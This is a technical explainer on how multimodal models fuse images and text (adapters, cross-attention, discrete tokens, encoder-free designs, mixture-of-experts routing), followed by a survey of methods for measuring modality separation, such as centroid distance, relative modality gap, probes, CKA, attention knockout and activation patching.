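# Modality separation inside multimodal models: early fusion, late fusion and mixture of experts

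## What are early fusion, late fusion and mixture of experts?

A multimodal model is a neural network that takes in more than one kind of input, or modality, usually text and images and often audio or video as well. Most current multimodal models are built around a language model, but they differ in how images enter it. In late fusion, a separate network processes the image first, while in early fusion one network processes image and text together from its first layer. Mixture of experts is a separate design choice for the language model, in which each layer contains many feed-forward networks side by side and each piece of input uses only a few of them.

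These choices can affect whether a model processes pictures and words in one common form or keeps them largely apart, passing a little information across near the end. A model could describe a photograph correctly either way, so we can't tell from its answers which it does. We can see where the two could stay apart by following one example through each design, a photograph of a dog on a beach with the caption "A dog runs along the beach".

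### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Most language models today are transformers, networks that work on a sequence of tokens. A text token is a word or a fragment of one from a fixed vocabulary, so the caption comes to six or seven tokens. The model first looks up each token's vector, a long list of numbers, in a table learned in training. In the 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, each vector has 4,096 numbers and passes through 32 layers, according to Alibaba's Qwen team.

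In the standard design, each layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward network. Attention moves information between tokens. It computes a query, a key and a value vector for every token, and the better one token's query matches another's key, the more the second token's value contributes to the first token's vector. This is how the vector at "runs" comes to include information about the dog. In most language models, information moves only from earlier tokens to later ones. The feed-forward network then processes each token separately. It expands the vector, applies a nonlinear function and shrinks the result back to the original width.

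Neither part replaces the token's vector. Each adds its output to it, so that after L such steps the vector is

x_L = x_0 + F_1(x_0) + F_2(x_1) + … + F_L(x_{L−1})

where x_0 is the vector at the input and F_l is the computation at step l. *LongCat-Next* (2026), a report from the Chinese company Meituan, writes out this sum for an image encoder, and it holds for a language model too. The running total is known as the residual stream. Since x_0 remains a term in the sum all the way up, whatever marks a vector as coming from an image can reach the last layer, unless some later step cancels it.

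### Late fusion: adapters and cross-attention

In an adapter model, the photograph first goes to an image encoder, usually a transformer pretrained on images or on images with captions. The encoder cuts the picture into square patches, and attention among the patches gives each patch's vector some context from the rest of the scene. A small network, the projector, then converts these vectors to the language model's width. They enter the sequence next to the caption's tokens, and the language model processes both the same way.

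LLaVA, released in 2023, made this recipe popular. *Efficient Universal Perception Encoder* (2026) follows the LLaVA-1.5 version to compare encoders. In its setup, an image of 336 by 336 pixels, split into patches of 14 by 14, yields 576 vectors, compared with six or seven for our caption. The first training stage uses 558,000 image-text pairs to train the projector alone, and the second uses 665,000 instruction examples to train the projector and the language model together. Neither stage changes the encoder, so the patches showing the dog go through an entire network of image-only processing before they are combined with the word "dog".

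Adapter models were still common in 2026. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes two, the 31B and the 26B-A4B, which share a 550-million-parameter encoder design. The developers kept the encoder frozen during pre-training. A setting caps each image at between 70 and 1,120 tokens. The survey *Positioning the Role of Mixture-of-Expert in Multimodal Learning* (Zheng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) also classes Kimi K2.5 and several other large models as adapter models.

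A cross-attention model has an image encoder as well, but the image vectors never join the text sequence. Extra attention layers sit among the language model's own, and in these the queries come from the text tokens while the keys and values come from the image:

softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

Here Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a key. The vector at "runs" can draw on the picture only at those layers. DeepMind's Flamingo (2022) is the best-known example. *Hierarchical Pre-Training of Vision Encoders with Large Language Model* (2026) connects encoder layers to language-model layers at several depths. *Towards Visually Grounded Multimodal Summarization via Cross-Modal Transformer and Gated Attention* (2026) adds a gate that starts near zero, so that training begins from the unchanged language model. The photograph has no tokens of its own in the language model's residual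 stream, so one cannot simply compare image tokens with text tokens there, as one can in an adapter model.

### Early fusion: image codes and raw patches

An early-fusion token model turns the photograph into a string of integers, the same format as text. An image tokenizer, trained beforehand, computes a vector for each region of the picture and finds the nearest entry in a codebook, a fixed list of learned vectors. The transformer receives only the number of that entry. Meta's Chameleon (2024) is the standard example. Its successor, *MoMa* (2024), describes Chameleon as turning an image of 512 by 512 pixels into 1,024 codes from a codebook of 8,192, all of which are included in the model's vocabulary of 65,536. The captioned photograph becomes about 1,030 integers, which all go through one embedding table and one transformer. The same model can also produce a picture by predicting codes.

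The compression is severe. A choice among 8,192 entries carries 13 bits, so 1,024 codes come to under two kilobytes, where the raw pixels take up nearly 800. *LongCat-Next* eases this with eight codebooks of 16,384 entries each. The first code approximates the region's vector, the second approximates the error that the first left over, and so on down:

r_l = r_{l−1} − q_l

where q_l is the codebook entry chosen at level l and r_l the error that remains. The transformer adds up the embeddings of all eight codes, so the region still costs it only one position in the sequence. *ARM* (2026) presents another discrete-token model of the same year.

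Both of these 2026 tokenizers contain a pretrained image encoder (SigLIP2 in *ARM*), which makes them harder to distinguish from late fusion, since the dog image still goes through a full image network. The difference is in how much of that network's output reaches the language model. In *LongCat-Next*, the language model receives only code numbers and learns its own vectors for them, starting from random values.

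An encoder-free model also does without the tokenizer. It cuts the image into patches and multiplies each patch's list of pixel values by a matrix. Shukor, Fini and colleagues at Apple and Sorbonne University trained models of this kind on images of 224 by 224 pixels in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (2025). Patches of 14 by 14 pixels give 256 image tokens, each produced from 588 numbers by one linear layer. Image tokens attend to each other in both directions, while text tokens attend only backwards, which worked better in their tests.

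Two much larger encoder-free models, Gemma 4 12B and Inkling, followed in 2026. *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (2026) counts them as the first large open-weight models of this kind to take text, audio and images. Gemma 4 12B is the only encoder-free model in its family. According to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report*, it takes patches of 48 by 48 pixels and has a single matrix of 35 million parameters in place of the 550-million-parameter encoder in the larger Gemma 4 models. The language model takes over the visual processing, according to Google's *Introducing Gemma 4 12B*. Inkling uses several linear layers that merge pixels step by step into one vector per patch, as Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* (2026) describes. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) calls this module a "hierarchical patch encoder", even though the model is classed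 as encoder-free. *From Pixels to Words* (2026) traces the idea back to smaller models, Fuyu in 2023 and EVE in 2024.

*How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) compares image input with and without an encoder. Both versions produce one token per 32-by-32-pixel region. The version with an encoder uses 27 transformer layers and roughly 400 million parameters. The encoder-free version, adapted from Gemma's, has only two linear layers, position information and some normalisation.

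### One name for several designs

"Early fusion" refers to quite different models in different sources. *MoMa* applies the term to Chameleon's discrete codes. Shukor and colleagues define it as one transformer with almost no modality-specific parameters and explicitly no discretisation of images, although they list Chameleon among early-fusion models later in the same paper. Qwen advertises "early fusion training" for Qwen3.5 but, on the same page, describes the model as a language model with a vision encoder, so the term there seems to refer to when images enter training. *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation* (2026) classifies even LLaVA as early fusion, because the image joins the text before the language model's first layer.

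To study separation, it is useful to classify models by whether the image passes through its own network before it meets text. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) makes roughly the same distinction in symbols. Leaving out the module that produces the output, late fusion is LLM({P_i(E_i(m_i))}), where each input m_i goes through its own encoder E_i and projector P_i. Early fusion is Transformer(∪ T(m_i)), where one operator T maps every input into a shared space from the start. By this standard, Qwen3.5 is an adapter model and therefore late fusion. Discrete-token models count as early fusion because of what their transformer does, although their tokenizers make this classification less clear.

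"Native" is also used inconsistently. Shukor and colleagues reserve it for models trained from scratch on all modalities together, without a pretrained language model or image encoder. Google DeepMind calls the entire Gemma 4 family natively multimodal, even though it uses frozen encoders, and Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.5* announcement uses the word for that series' largest open model. Training history and architecture are independent. Shukor and colleagues trained both early-fusion and late-fusion models from scratch, and *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) trains a transformer from scratch on text and images, using a frozen encoder for the images.

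### Mixture of experts

In an ordinary, or dense, transformer every token goes through the same feed-forward network in a given layer. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer has N of these networks, the experts, and a router that decides which of them a token uses. The router is usually one matrix. It turns the token's vector x into a score for each expert, a softmax or similar function converts the scores into weights g_i(x), and the layer runs only the k experts with the highest weights:

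y = Σ g_i(x) E_i(x), summed over the top k experts

Zheng and colleagues write the same computation with a mask of zeros and ones in place of the top-k rule, and add the token's old vector to the sum, as the residual stream requires. Suppose a layer has four experts and k is 2, and a patch of the dog's fur receives weights of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. The output is then 0.5 times the first expert's result plus 0.3 times the second's (some models rescale the two weights to sum to one). The model does not run the other two experts for this patch. The next layer has its own router, which chooses from a different set of experts.

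Mixture of experts is attractive because it allows a larger model without a matching increase in computation per token. Inkling has 975 billion parameters, of which 41 billion are active for any token. Thinking Machines Lab says the model routes each token to 6 of 256 experts, plus 2 shared experts that every token uses. Shukor and colleagues used only 8 experts, with one active per token.

Left to itself, a router can settle on a few favourites. An expert that receives more tokens early on gets more training, improves, and so attracts still more tokens, while others stay nearly untrained. Developers counter this collapse with a load-balancing loss, an extra penalty for uneven use. A common form, from Google's Switch Transformer, is

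loss = α N Σ f_i P_i

where f_i is the share of tokens that go to expert i, P_i is the average weight that the router gives it, and α sets the strength of the penalty. With eight experts in perfectly even use the sum times N equals 1; if one expert takes everything with full weight, it equals 8. Shukor and colleagues gave their balancing loss a strength of 0.01. Another approach has no extra loss: the training procedure adds a small bias to each expert's score and keeps adjusting it, up for neglected experts and down for overloaded ones. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) trains its encoder-free MoE models without an auxiliary loss.

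Balancing still allows experts to divide by modality, because the formula does not take modality into account. If half the tokens in a batch come from images, four experts can take all the image tokens and four all the text tokens, and the load is perfectly even. The effect of balancing depends largely on how much data developers measure the balance over. If they enforce it within each document, the tokens from a page of pure text have to spread over all eight experts, so the formula penalizes a clean split by modality.

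Developers can also impose the split through modality-aware routing, in which a fixed rule restricts each modality to its own experts. *Beyond Language Modeling* uses the simplest version, with one feed-forward network for text tokens and one for image tokens in each layer. *MoMa* gives each modality a group of experts and lets a learned router choose within the group. In modality-agnostic routing, any token may go to any expert, and the router learns its choices along with the rest of the model. *LongCat-Next* uses this approach, as does Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, according to Zheng and colleagues. If the experts in such a model still divide into image experts and text experts, the division is emergent, meaning that it developed during training without a rule requiring it.

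### Three senses of separation

The claim that a model keeps images and text separate can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

Separation in representations concerns where image and text vectors lie relative to each other. In the residual stream, the vectors for the patch that shows the dog and for the word "dog" may point in similar directions or lie in different regions of the space. When image and text vectors form two distinct clusters in a shared space, researchers call this a modality gap.

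Separation in information flow depends on what information attention moves between modalities. The vector at "runs" may draw on the dog's patches heavily, hardly at all, or only in a narrow band of layers. Separation in the weights used depends on which parameters process each modality. For example, the fur patch and the word "dog" may activate the same experts or different ones. In a dense model, they may activate the same or different hidden units of the feed-forward network.

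The three do not always occur together. *Beyond Language Modeling* uses completely separate feed-forward weights for images and text, but image and text tokens still interact through attention at every layer. Two encoders that never exchange information can learn to produce similar vectors for a photograph and its caption, because the training objective rewards the match.

A dense early-fusion model can still process text and images separately, even though both pass through the same weight matrices. Suppose text vectors are zero in the second half of their entries and image vectors are zero in the first half. A weight matrix can then consist of two blocks, one for each half, with zeros everywhere else, so that the model effectively contains two networks. Attention can also separate the modalities, since a text query that matches image keys very poorly gives the image tokens a weight close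 to zero. But training could just as well produce a model in which image patches of a dog and the word "dog" share a direction and use the same weights. The outcome is almost as open with late fusion, because a projector could in principle place the dog patches very close to the embedding of "dog".

A few things do follow from the design alone. Modality-aware routing fixes which experts each modality uses. If each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, and a photograph comes before its caption, the image tokens cannot receive any information from the caption, however thoroughly the model mixes the two afterwards.

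## How is the separation of image and text representations measured?

Researchers first measured the distance between image and text vectors in contrastive models, of which OpenAI's CLIP is the best known. CLIP never puts an image and a sentence through the same network. One encoder turns a whole image into a single vector, another turns a whole caption into a single vector, and the model scales both to length 1. Training takes a batch of image-caption pairs and, for each image i, lowers

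loss_i = −log [ exp(x_i·y_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(x_i·y_j / τ) ]

where x_i is the image's vector, y_j runs over all the captions in the batch, and τ is a number called the temperature. A second term swaps the roles of images and captions. The loss falls when an image is closer to its own caption than to the others, and a low temperature makes it punish near misses severely.

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found in *Mind the Gap* that CLIP's image vectors and caption vectors fill separate regions, although one would expect the photograph of the dog and its caption to end up in almost the same place. On 5,000 image-caption pairs, the centres of the two groups were 0.82 apart on a sphere of radius 1. The paper introduced the term "modality gap".

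### Why contrastive models have a gap

Liang and colleagues trace the gap partly to the encoders' random initial weights. An untrained encoder maps all its inputs into a narrow cone. In one untrained image network, the average cosine similarity between the representations of two inputs was 0.99. Two encoders with different random weights have different cones, and training keeps those cones apart. When the researchers reduced the gap to 0.04 before training, it grew back to 0.75. With the ordinary initialization, it was 1.30 after training.

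Later experiments cast doubt on the difference between pictures and words as the cause of the gap. In *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024), Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe still found a gap after removing the other suspected causes, and proposed calling it the "contrastive gap". In *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026), Mager, Nassar and Hansen gave two encoders identical starting weights and fed both of them images of handwritten digits. The centres still moved 0.75 apart at a temperature of 0.01, compared with 0.07 at a temperature of 0.09.

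*Two Effects, One Trigger* (Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2024) attributes the gap between image and text representations to an imbalance of information. A caption mentions only a few of the things in a picture, and the image encoder can't predict which ones. On synthetic images, the gap shrank as captions included more attributes and closed when they described everything. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (Yi, Douady and Chen, 2025) argues instead that the gap arises because each modality collapses into its own lower-dimensional subspace. But simulations in *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues, 2026) produced a gap without any such collapse.

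The dispute isn't settled, though several of these results fit one description, in which the encoders cannot match every pair perfectly and a low temperature means the remaining errors are heavily penalized. The implications for language models that take in images are less clear. These models learn mainly by predicting the next token, with no loss that pushes mismatched pairs apart, so a gap in their residual stream would need its own explanation. The same measures can still be applied to these models, with some adjustment.

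### Distances between two clouds

The simplest measure, and the one behind the figure of 0.82, is centroid distance. It averages the image vectors, averages the text vectors and takes the distance between the two averages:

gap = ‖ (1/N) Σ x_i − (1/N) Σ y_i ‖

For vectors of length 1, the distance between the centres of the image and text clouds lies between 0 and 2. Schrodi and colleagues point out that this distance does not account for how spread out the clouds are. A distance of 0.8 between two tight clusters is a wider separation than 0.8 between clouds that cover most of the sphere. The measure also does not depend on which caption belongs to which image. Rotating one cloud around its own centre could put every photograph beside the wrong caption without changing the distance. Grassucci, Cicchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics*, therefore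 also report the average cosine similarity of true pairs.

A small distance between centroids also doesn't guarantee that image and text representations have mixed. Mager and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP with two altered losses, and both reduced the centroid distance to 0.12, from 0.88 with the standard loss. A linear classifier could still tell images from text 74% of the time with one altered loss and 80% with the other, compared with 50% for guessing.

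The relative modality gap, which Schrodi and colleagues introduced, corrects for both spread and pairing:

RMG = P / (W + P)

The measure compares P, the average distance between an image and its own caption, with W, the average distance between two different inputs of the same modality. Distance is one minus the cosine similarity, divided by two so that it ranges from 0 to 1. A score above 0.5 means that an image is typically farther from its own caption than from a random other image. On one captioning dataset, CLIP models trained on filtered and unfiltered versions of the same web data scored between about 0.45 and 0.60. Scores near 0.5 are ambiguous, because image and text representations that were perfectly mixed but randomly paired would also score 0.5.

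It also needs pairs of image and text representations, but individual tokens in a residual stream don't come in such pairs, because no single word of the caption corresponds to the patch of fur. Researchers can first average all the tokens of an image and all the tokens of its caption, but this discards the variation among the tokens in each.

Many studies of language models use plain cosine similarity instead, cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖), and compare its average within a modality to its average across modalities. The comparison is essential because of the cone effect. In CLIP's own image transformer, two arbitrary pictures have an average cosine of 0.47, so a cosine of 0.3 between an image and a text could indicate separation in one model and thorough mixing in another. For vectors of length 1, these averages contain the centroid distance:

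gap² = C_image + C_text − 2 C_cross

where each C is the average cosine over all pairs of that kind, counting each vector's pair with itself.

### A worked example: cosines and a probe

In *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2026) studied how a model keeps track of whether something came from the image or the caption. They first measured how much image tokens and caption tokens differ before the language model's first layer processes them. They took one image token and one caption token from each of 200 examples in a dataset, and repeated this for 16 combinations of model and dataset.

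The average cosine was 0.325 between pairs of image tokens and 0.101 between pairs of caption tokens, which gives an average of 0.213 within a modality. Between image and caption tokens, the average was 0.020. With every vector scaled to length 1, the formula above gives a squared distance between the centroids of 0.325 + 0.101 − 0.040 = 0.386, or a distance of about 0.62.

The cross-modal cosine of 0.020 is weak evidence of separation by itself, because nearly all pairs of unrelated vectors in a high-dimensional space have cosines close to zero. Two random directions in d dimensions have an expected cosine of zero with a standard deviation of 1/√d, which is 1/64, or about 0.016, at a width of 4,096. If the caption tokens had also averaged 0.02 among themselves, the cross-modal figure would not have been evidence of a difference between modalities. The evidence for separation is the contrast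 with the within-modality values, and most of that contrast comes from the image tokens. Their average cosine of 0.325 implies that they share a common component, of length roughly 0.57 if each vector has length 1. The common component of the caption tokens is much smaller.

Hua and colleagues also trained a linear probe, a classifier that computes

p(image) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + b)))

from a token's vector x, with the weights w and the offset b learned from labelled examples. With 400 vectors in thousands of dimensions, such a probe can usually fit any labels at all on its training data, so only its accuracy on other tokens counts. They trained on two thirds of the tokens, tested on the remaining third and rotated the thirds. The probe scored 0.999. With shuffled labels it scored 0.491.

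The shuffled run is a version of an idea that John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). A powerful probe can succeed through its own learning capacity, so they subtract its accuracy on a meaningless task:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that when the difference is small, we can't tell whether the probe used the property in question or something spurious. Here the difference is 0.508, about as large as it can be with two equally common classes. But shuffling is a mild control, because the labels of the test tokens are random too, so no probe, however powerful, could beat 0.5 on them. In Hewitt and Liang's stricter control, each word has a fixed random label, which a probe can memorise and reuse when the word appears in the test.

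The larger problem is that the probe can't rank the models by how far apart they keep the modalities. All 16 combinations scored close to 1, and a probe can score 0.999 whether the difference is tiny or huge. Suppose the vectors for the dog photograph and its caption each have 4,096 entries, all of size 1, and differ only in the sign of the last. Their cosine is 0.9995, so they are almost the same vector, yet a probe that reads the last entry is right every time. A more informative test would count how many directions a researcher has to delete before the probe fails.

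### Clusters, neighbours and kernel alignment

Another approach groups the vectors without using their labels and then checks what each group contains. Serra, Ortu and colleagues (2024), in *The Narrow Gate*, do this with a density-based clustering algorithm and report homogeneity,

h = 1 − H(modality | cluster) / H(modality)

where H is entropy, the uncertainty about a token's modality. The score is 1 if every cluster is purely image or purely text, and 0 if knowing the cluster doesn't help. With equal numbers of both, clusters that are all 90% one modality score only 0.53, so the measure drops quickly once mixing begins. It stayed at 1 through all layers of Chameleon and of Emu3, another early-fusion token model, and fell to about 0.6 late in LLaVA. A high score is easy to obtain when the algorithm finds many small clusters (with one token per cluster it is always 1), and a score of 1 doesn't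 indicate how far apart the clusters are.

Neighbourhood overlap addresses meaning. For each of n inputs, it takes the k nearest neighbours in a layer and counts how many are also neighbours in some reference:

χ = (1/nk) Σ |N_layer(i) ∩ N_reference(i)|

Serra and colleagues set k to 30 and, in one test, used 100 photographs from each of 100 animal classes, treating photographs of the same class as neighbours. If 12 of the 30 photographs nearest to our dog show the same breed, the dog contributes 0.4. Random neighbours would give about 0.01. The score shows which tokens carry the animal's identity, wherever they are in the space. The same formula tests whether images and captions have matching neighbourhoods when caption vectors are the reference.

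Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares similarity structures in full. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for comparing networks. Let X hold one row per image and Y one row per matching caption, and subtract from each column its mean. Then

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The result is high when images that resemble each other in X have captions that resemble each other in Y. Rotating either set, or multiplying it by a constant, changes nothing.

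Subtracting the means removes any constant offset between the two sets, including the distance between their centroids, as the survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) notes. Chowers and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, contrastive training ends with every caption at the same fixed offset from its image, at right angles to all the variation within each modality. In that case, CKA and neighbourhood overlap between images and captions would both equal 1, even though a probe could still separate the modalities perfectly. Retrieval would also work, because the offset adds the same amount to every squared distance between an image and a caption and so leaves their order unchanged. This may be why Grassucci and colleagues found that closing the gap hardly affected retrieval but clearly improved clustering.

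The standard formula has a second problem, which appears with small samples. In *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) show that it approaches 1 for unrelated random data when there are many more dimensions than examples. Their approximation gives about 0.95 for 200 examples in 4,096 dimensions, while a debiased version stays near zero for the same data. They also recommend reporting a shuffled control, with captions that no longer match the images.

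### What can distort the numbers

In most prompts the image comes first, so image tokens have early positions and text tokens have late ones. Vectors inside the model also carry information about position, so a probe that relies only on position will appear to detect modality perfectly. Hua and colleagues largely avoid this problem by measuring before the first layer. For deeper layers, one remedy is a control from a study of text reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shuffles labels only among vectors at the same position and checks that a probe trained on the true labels still does better. Using this control for modality requires some prompts with the image first and others with the text first, because otherwise all vectors at a given position would have the same label.

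Some measures of separation depend on the length of the vectors, while cosine similarity depends only on their direction. If an image vector points the same way as a text vector but is ten times as long, their cosine is 1 even though the distance between them is nine times the shorter vector's length. A clustering algorithm based on distance would probably put them in different clusters. It isn't obvious which measure describes the model better. Most current transformers rescale each vector before attention and the feed-forward network use it, which removes the difference in length, but a longer vector changes direction less when a layer adds its output.

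A few large entries can also dominate a cosine. Schrodi and colleagues found that most of CLIP's dimensions have similar averages for images and text, but that two dimensions are enough to separate the modalities perfectly. They illustrate the effect of such entries with an image vector (8, 0.6, 0.7, 0.3), its true caption (5, 0.13, 0.035, 0.02) and a wrong caption (5, 1.5, 0.7, 0.45). The true caption has the higher cosine with the image, 0.995 against 0.975. Without the first entry, the wrong caption scores higher, 0.917 against 0.822. Because a reported cosine may reflect only a handful of dimensions out of thousands, repeating the measurement without them is worthwhile.

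Differences in content can also distort the measurement. If the images show dogs and the text consists of questions about arithmetic, some of the distance between them has nothing to do with modality. Hua and colleagues deliberately use captions that describe a different scene from the image. This suits their main experiment, but it means their figures can't be used to tell whether a patch of fur is closer to "dog" than to "car". The choice of dataset affects the result even when the images and text match. *On the Cone Effect and Modality Gap in Medical Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) reports a markedly larger gap on medical data, which is less varied than ordinary photographs.

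Many papers illustrate separation with a t-SNE or UMAP plot, which shows each vector as a dot. These methods are designed to keep near neighbours together, and they adjust their scale to the local density. The empty space between two clusters therefore doesn't represent a distance, and a modest gap can look as wide as a large one. Different settings can also split or merge clusters, so any separation that a plot suggests still needs to be measured.

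### Intervening in the model

These measures all describe where vectors lie, but they don't show whether the model uses that arrangement. A probe may detect modality along a direction that no later layer uses, and image and text vectors can stay far apart while attention carries everything important from one to the other. To test whether the model uses the separation, researchers change something inside the model and observe the output.

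Attention knockout tests whether a model needs text tokens to read image tokens directly in particular layers. Suppose the prompt is the dog photograph followed by the question "What animal is this?", and the model normally answers correctly. The researcher runs it again with one change: in a chosen band of layers, the attention weights with which text tokens read image tokens are set to zero in every attention head. (Some implementations block the scores before the softmax, so that the remaining weights still sum to one.) If accuracy collapses over many such prompts, the model needed that direct route in those layers. If accuracy hardly changes, the information reached the text tokens in earlier layers, reaches them in later ones or takes an indirect route. Repeating the test for other bands of layers shows where the information passes from image tokens to text tokens.

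Image information can also reach the text indirectly, because a marker token after the image can collect information from the patches and text tokens can then attend to the marker. Serra and colleagues found that blocking this one token harmed performance in Chameleon and Emu3 more than blocking all the image tokens. A knockout also puts the model in a state that did not occur in training, so some of the damage may come from the disruption itself rather than the loss of image information. Blocking a similar number of unrelated tokens gives a baseline for this effect.

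Activation patching tests what a particular vector contributes. It takes two inputs, for example a photograph of a cat and a photograph of a dog, each paired with the same question.

1. Run the model on the cat and save the vector at one position and one layer.
2. Run it on the dog, and at the same position and layer replace the vector with the saved one.
3. Let the remaining layers continue from there, and compare the answer with the one for the cat.

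Serra and colleagues score the result as Σ min(q_i, p_i), where q_i is the probability that the patched model gives to answer i and p_i is its probability in the cat run. For example, if the cat run gives "cat" 0.9, "dog" 0.05 and everything else 0.05, and the dog run gives 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, the overlap before patching is 0.2. If patching changes the dog run's probabilities to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the overlap rises to 0.7. One vector was then enough to move most of the probability from "dog" to "cat". A failed patch is harder to interpret, because other positions may hold copies of the same information.

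Hua and colleagues supplemented their cosine measurements with a variant of patching. Many models place special tokens around an image, and the prompts introduced the text with "Caption:". Without these markers, the three models they studied most closely could still report what was in the image, but their accuracy in reporting the caption on request fell to about chance. The researchers then ran the model with the markers present, saved the vectors at the image and caption tokens, and inserted them into a second run without markers. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, caption reporting recovered to around 0.6 in two of the models. The markers must have added information about the source to the neighbouring tokens during processing. Measurements at the embedding layer couldn't have detected this information, because it is added later. A probe at a later layer might have detected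 it, but wouldn't have shown that the answer depended on it.

### Which measure answers which question

To compare an early-fusion model with a late-fusion one, researchers need to give both the same images and text, examine layers at comparable depth, and use at least one measure of geometry and one intervention. None of these methods measures which weights a token uses. Determining that in mixture-of-experts models requires separate measures based on the entropy and divergence of routing.

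| Question | Suitable measure | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| How far apart are image and text vectors as groups? | Centroid distance, or cosine within and across modalities | Whether matching content lies together |
| Is an image close to its own caption? | Relative modality gap, or average cosine of true pairs | Differences between individual tokens |
| Does a vector reveal its modality at all? | Linear probe on new tokens, with controls | The size of the difference |
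| Do tokens group by modality? | Cluster homogeneity | The distance between groups |
| Do images and text arrange the same content alike? | Neighbourhood overlap or debiased CKA | A constant offset between them |
| Does the answer depend on text reading the image directly at certain layers? | Attention knockout | Detours through other tokens |
| Can the vector at one position change the answer? | Activation patching | Copies of the information elsewhere |

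## How far apart are images and text in adapter models?

The cosines that Hua and colleagues measured show that the vectors a projector passes to a language model are unlike word embeddings. Yet an adapter model can describe the photograph of the dog even if its developers trained only the projector and froze the language model, so that none of the language model's weights ever changed in response to an image.

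### Separate cones, similar updates

In *Implicit Multimodal Alignment*, Shukor and Cord (2024) considered three explanations for how a language model can process images. The projector might translate images into something like a foreign language, so that the model effectively receives text. The language model might contain subnetworks that happen to suit images. Or the same weights might work for both image and text vectors despite their differences.

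Shukor and Cord kept the language model Vicuna-v1.5-7B frozen and trained small mapping modules to feed it images, video and audio. Some of these models had a separate module for each dataset and used encoders that had not previously been aligned with text. Others, variants of LLaVA-1.5, used one module for several tasks. Shukor and Cord averaged the token vectors of each example, then compared the image and text averages in the residual stream after each layer and, within each layer, at the outputs of attention, the feed-forward network and the normalisation steps.

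In the residual stream, image and text vectors stayed in separate narrow cones at every depth. Image vectors also changed much less from layer to layer than text vectors, which changed drastically in the first few layers. This counts against a full translation of images into text. Inside the layers, image and text vectors were much more alike, especially just after attention, where their cosine similarity was 0.45 in the Vicuna models and 0.58 in the LLaVA variant, compared with 0.1 and 0.15 in the residual stream. Shukor and Cord call this implicit multimodal alignment, because the training loss has no term for it. They attribute it largely to the architecture. Normalisation brings image and text vectors to comparable lengths before a layer processes them, and the layer then adds a small update to each. The updates can be similar while the vectors in the residual stream remain far apart.

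To compare weights, Shukor and Cord pruned 30% or 50% of them for each dataset, keeping those that scored highest on a measure combining a weight's size with the activations passing through it. The sets kept for two visual question-answering datasets had an intersection over union of 0.69. One of those sets had an intersection over union of 0.67 with the set for audio captions and 0.65 with the set for plain text. Swapping sets between modalities reduced performance only slightly. Much of this overlap is expected, though, because two random sets that each keep 70% of the weights have an intersection over union of about 0.54, and the measure favours the same large weights whatever the input.

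To tell whether a dog's image patches are closer to "dog" than to "car", we need to compare matching and mismatched pairs, because a cosine of 0.45 between averages doesn't show this. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) makes this comparison for Gemma 3 4B. The absolute similarities varied erratically across layers, but matching image-concept pairs scored reliably higher than mismatched ones in early and late layers.

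### Reading image tokens with words in context

If an image vector carries the meaning "dog", we should be able to translate it into words. An older technique, the logit lens, multiplies the vector by the model's output matrix to see which words score highest. Another compares the vector with the model's input embeddings. Both give poor results for image tokens, which could mean that the tokens have little verbal meaning or that the output matrix and input embeddings contain the wrong vectors for the comparison.

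Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) argue in *LatentLens* that input embeddings are the wrong vectors to compare with image tokens. An input embedding represents a word before the model has read its context, whereas an image encoder has already combined each patch with its surroundings. They therefore ran almost 3 million image captions through the language model and stored the vectors of words in context at eight layers. LatentLens finds the five stored vectors with the highest cosine similarity to each image token. A GPT-5 judge then sees the marked patch with its immediate neighbours and decides whether any of the five words fits. The judge agreed substantially with human annotators (Cohen's kappa of 0.68).

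Across 15 models and all the layers studied, the judge rated 68% of image tokens interpretable with LatentLens, 32% with input embeddings and 24% with the logit lens. In nine of these models only the projector had been trained, and most scored between 60% and 85% at every layer. Three of the nine used DINOv2, an image encoder trained without text. Using a linear projector made no substantial difference. Results varied more among finished models, from 86% for Molmo-7B-D to around a third for Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B.

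Image vectors at the input tended to resemble text vectors from the middle of the network, often layer 8 or 16. Krojer and colleagues call this the Mid-Layer Leap. It suggests that part of the distance Hua and colleagues measured comes from a difference in depth, because their image tokens had already passed through an encoder, while their caption tokens were embeddings taken straight from the vocabulary table.

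The 68% probably overstates the method's success somewhat. A word counts as fitting if it describes something elsewhere in the image, and the stored words come from photo captions, so even a random one ("wall", "man", "sky") is more likely to fit than a random fragment from the model's vocabulary. The nearest text vector can also be the right word and still be far from the image vector. Krojer and colleagues did not test whether the meanings they read off affect what the model does next.

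### Local regions that hold both modalities

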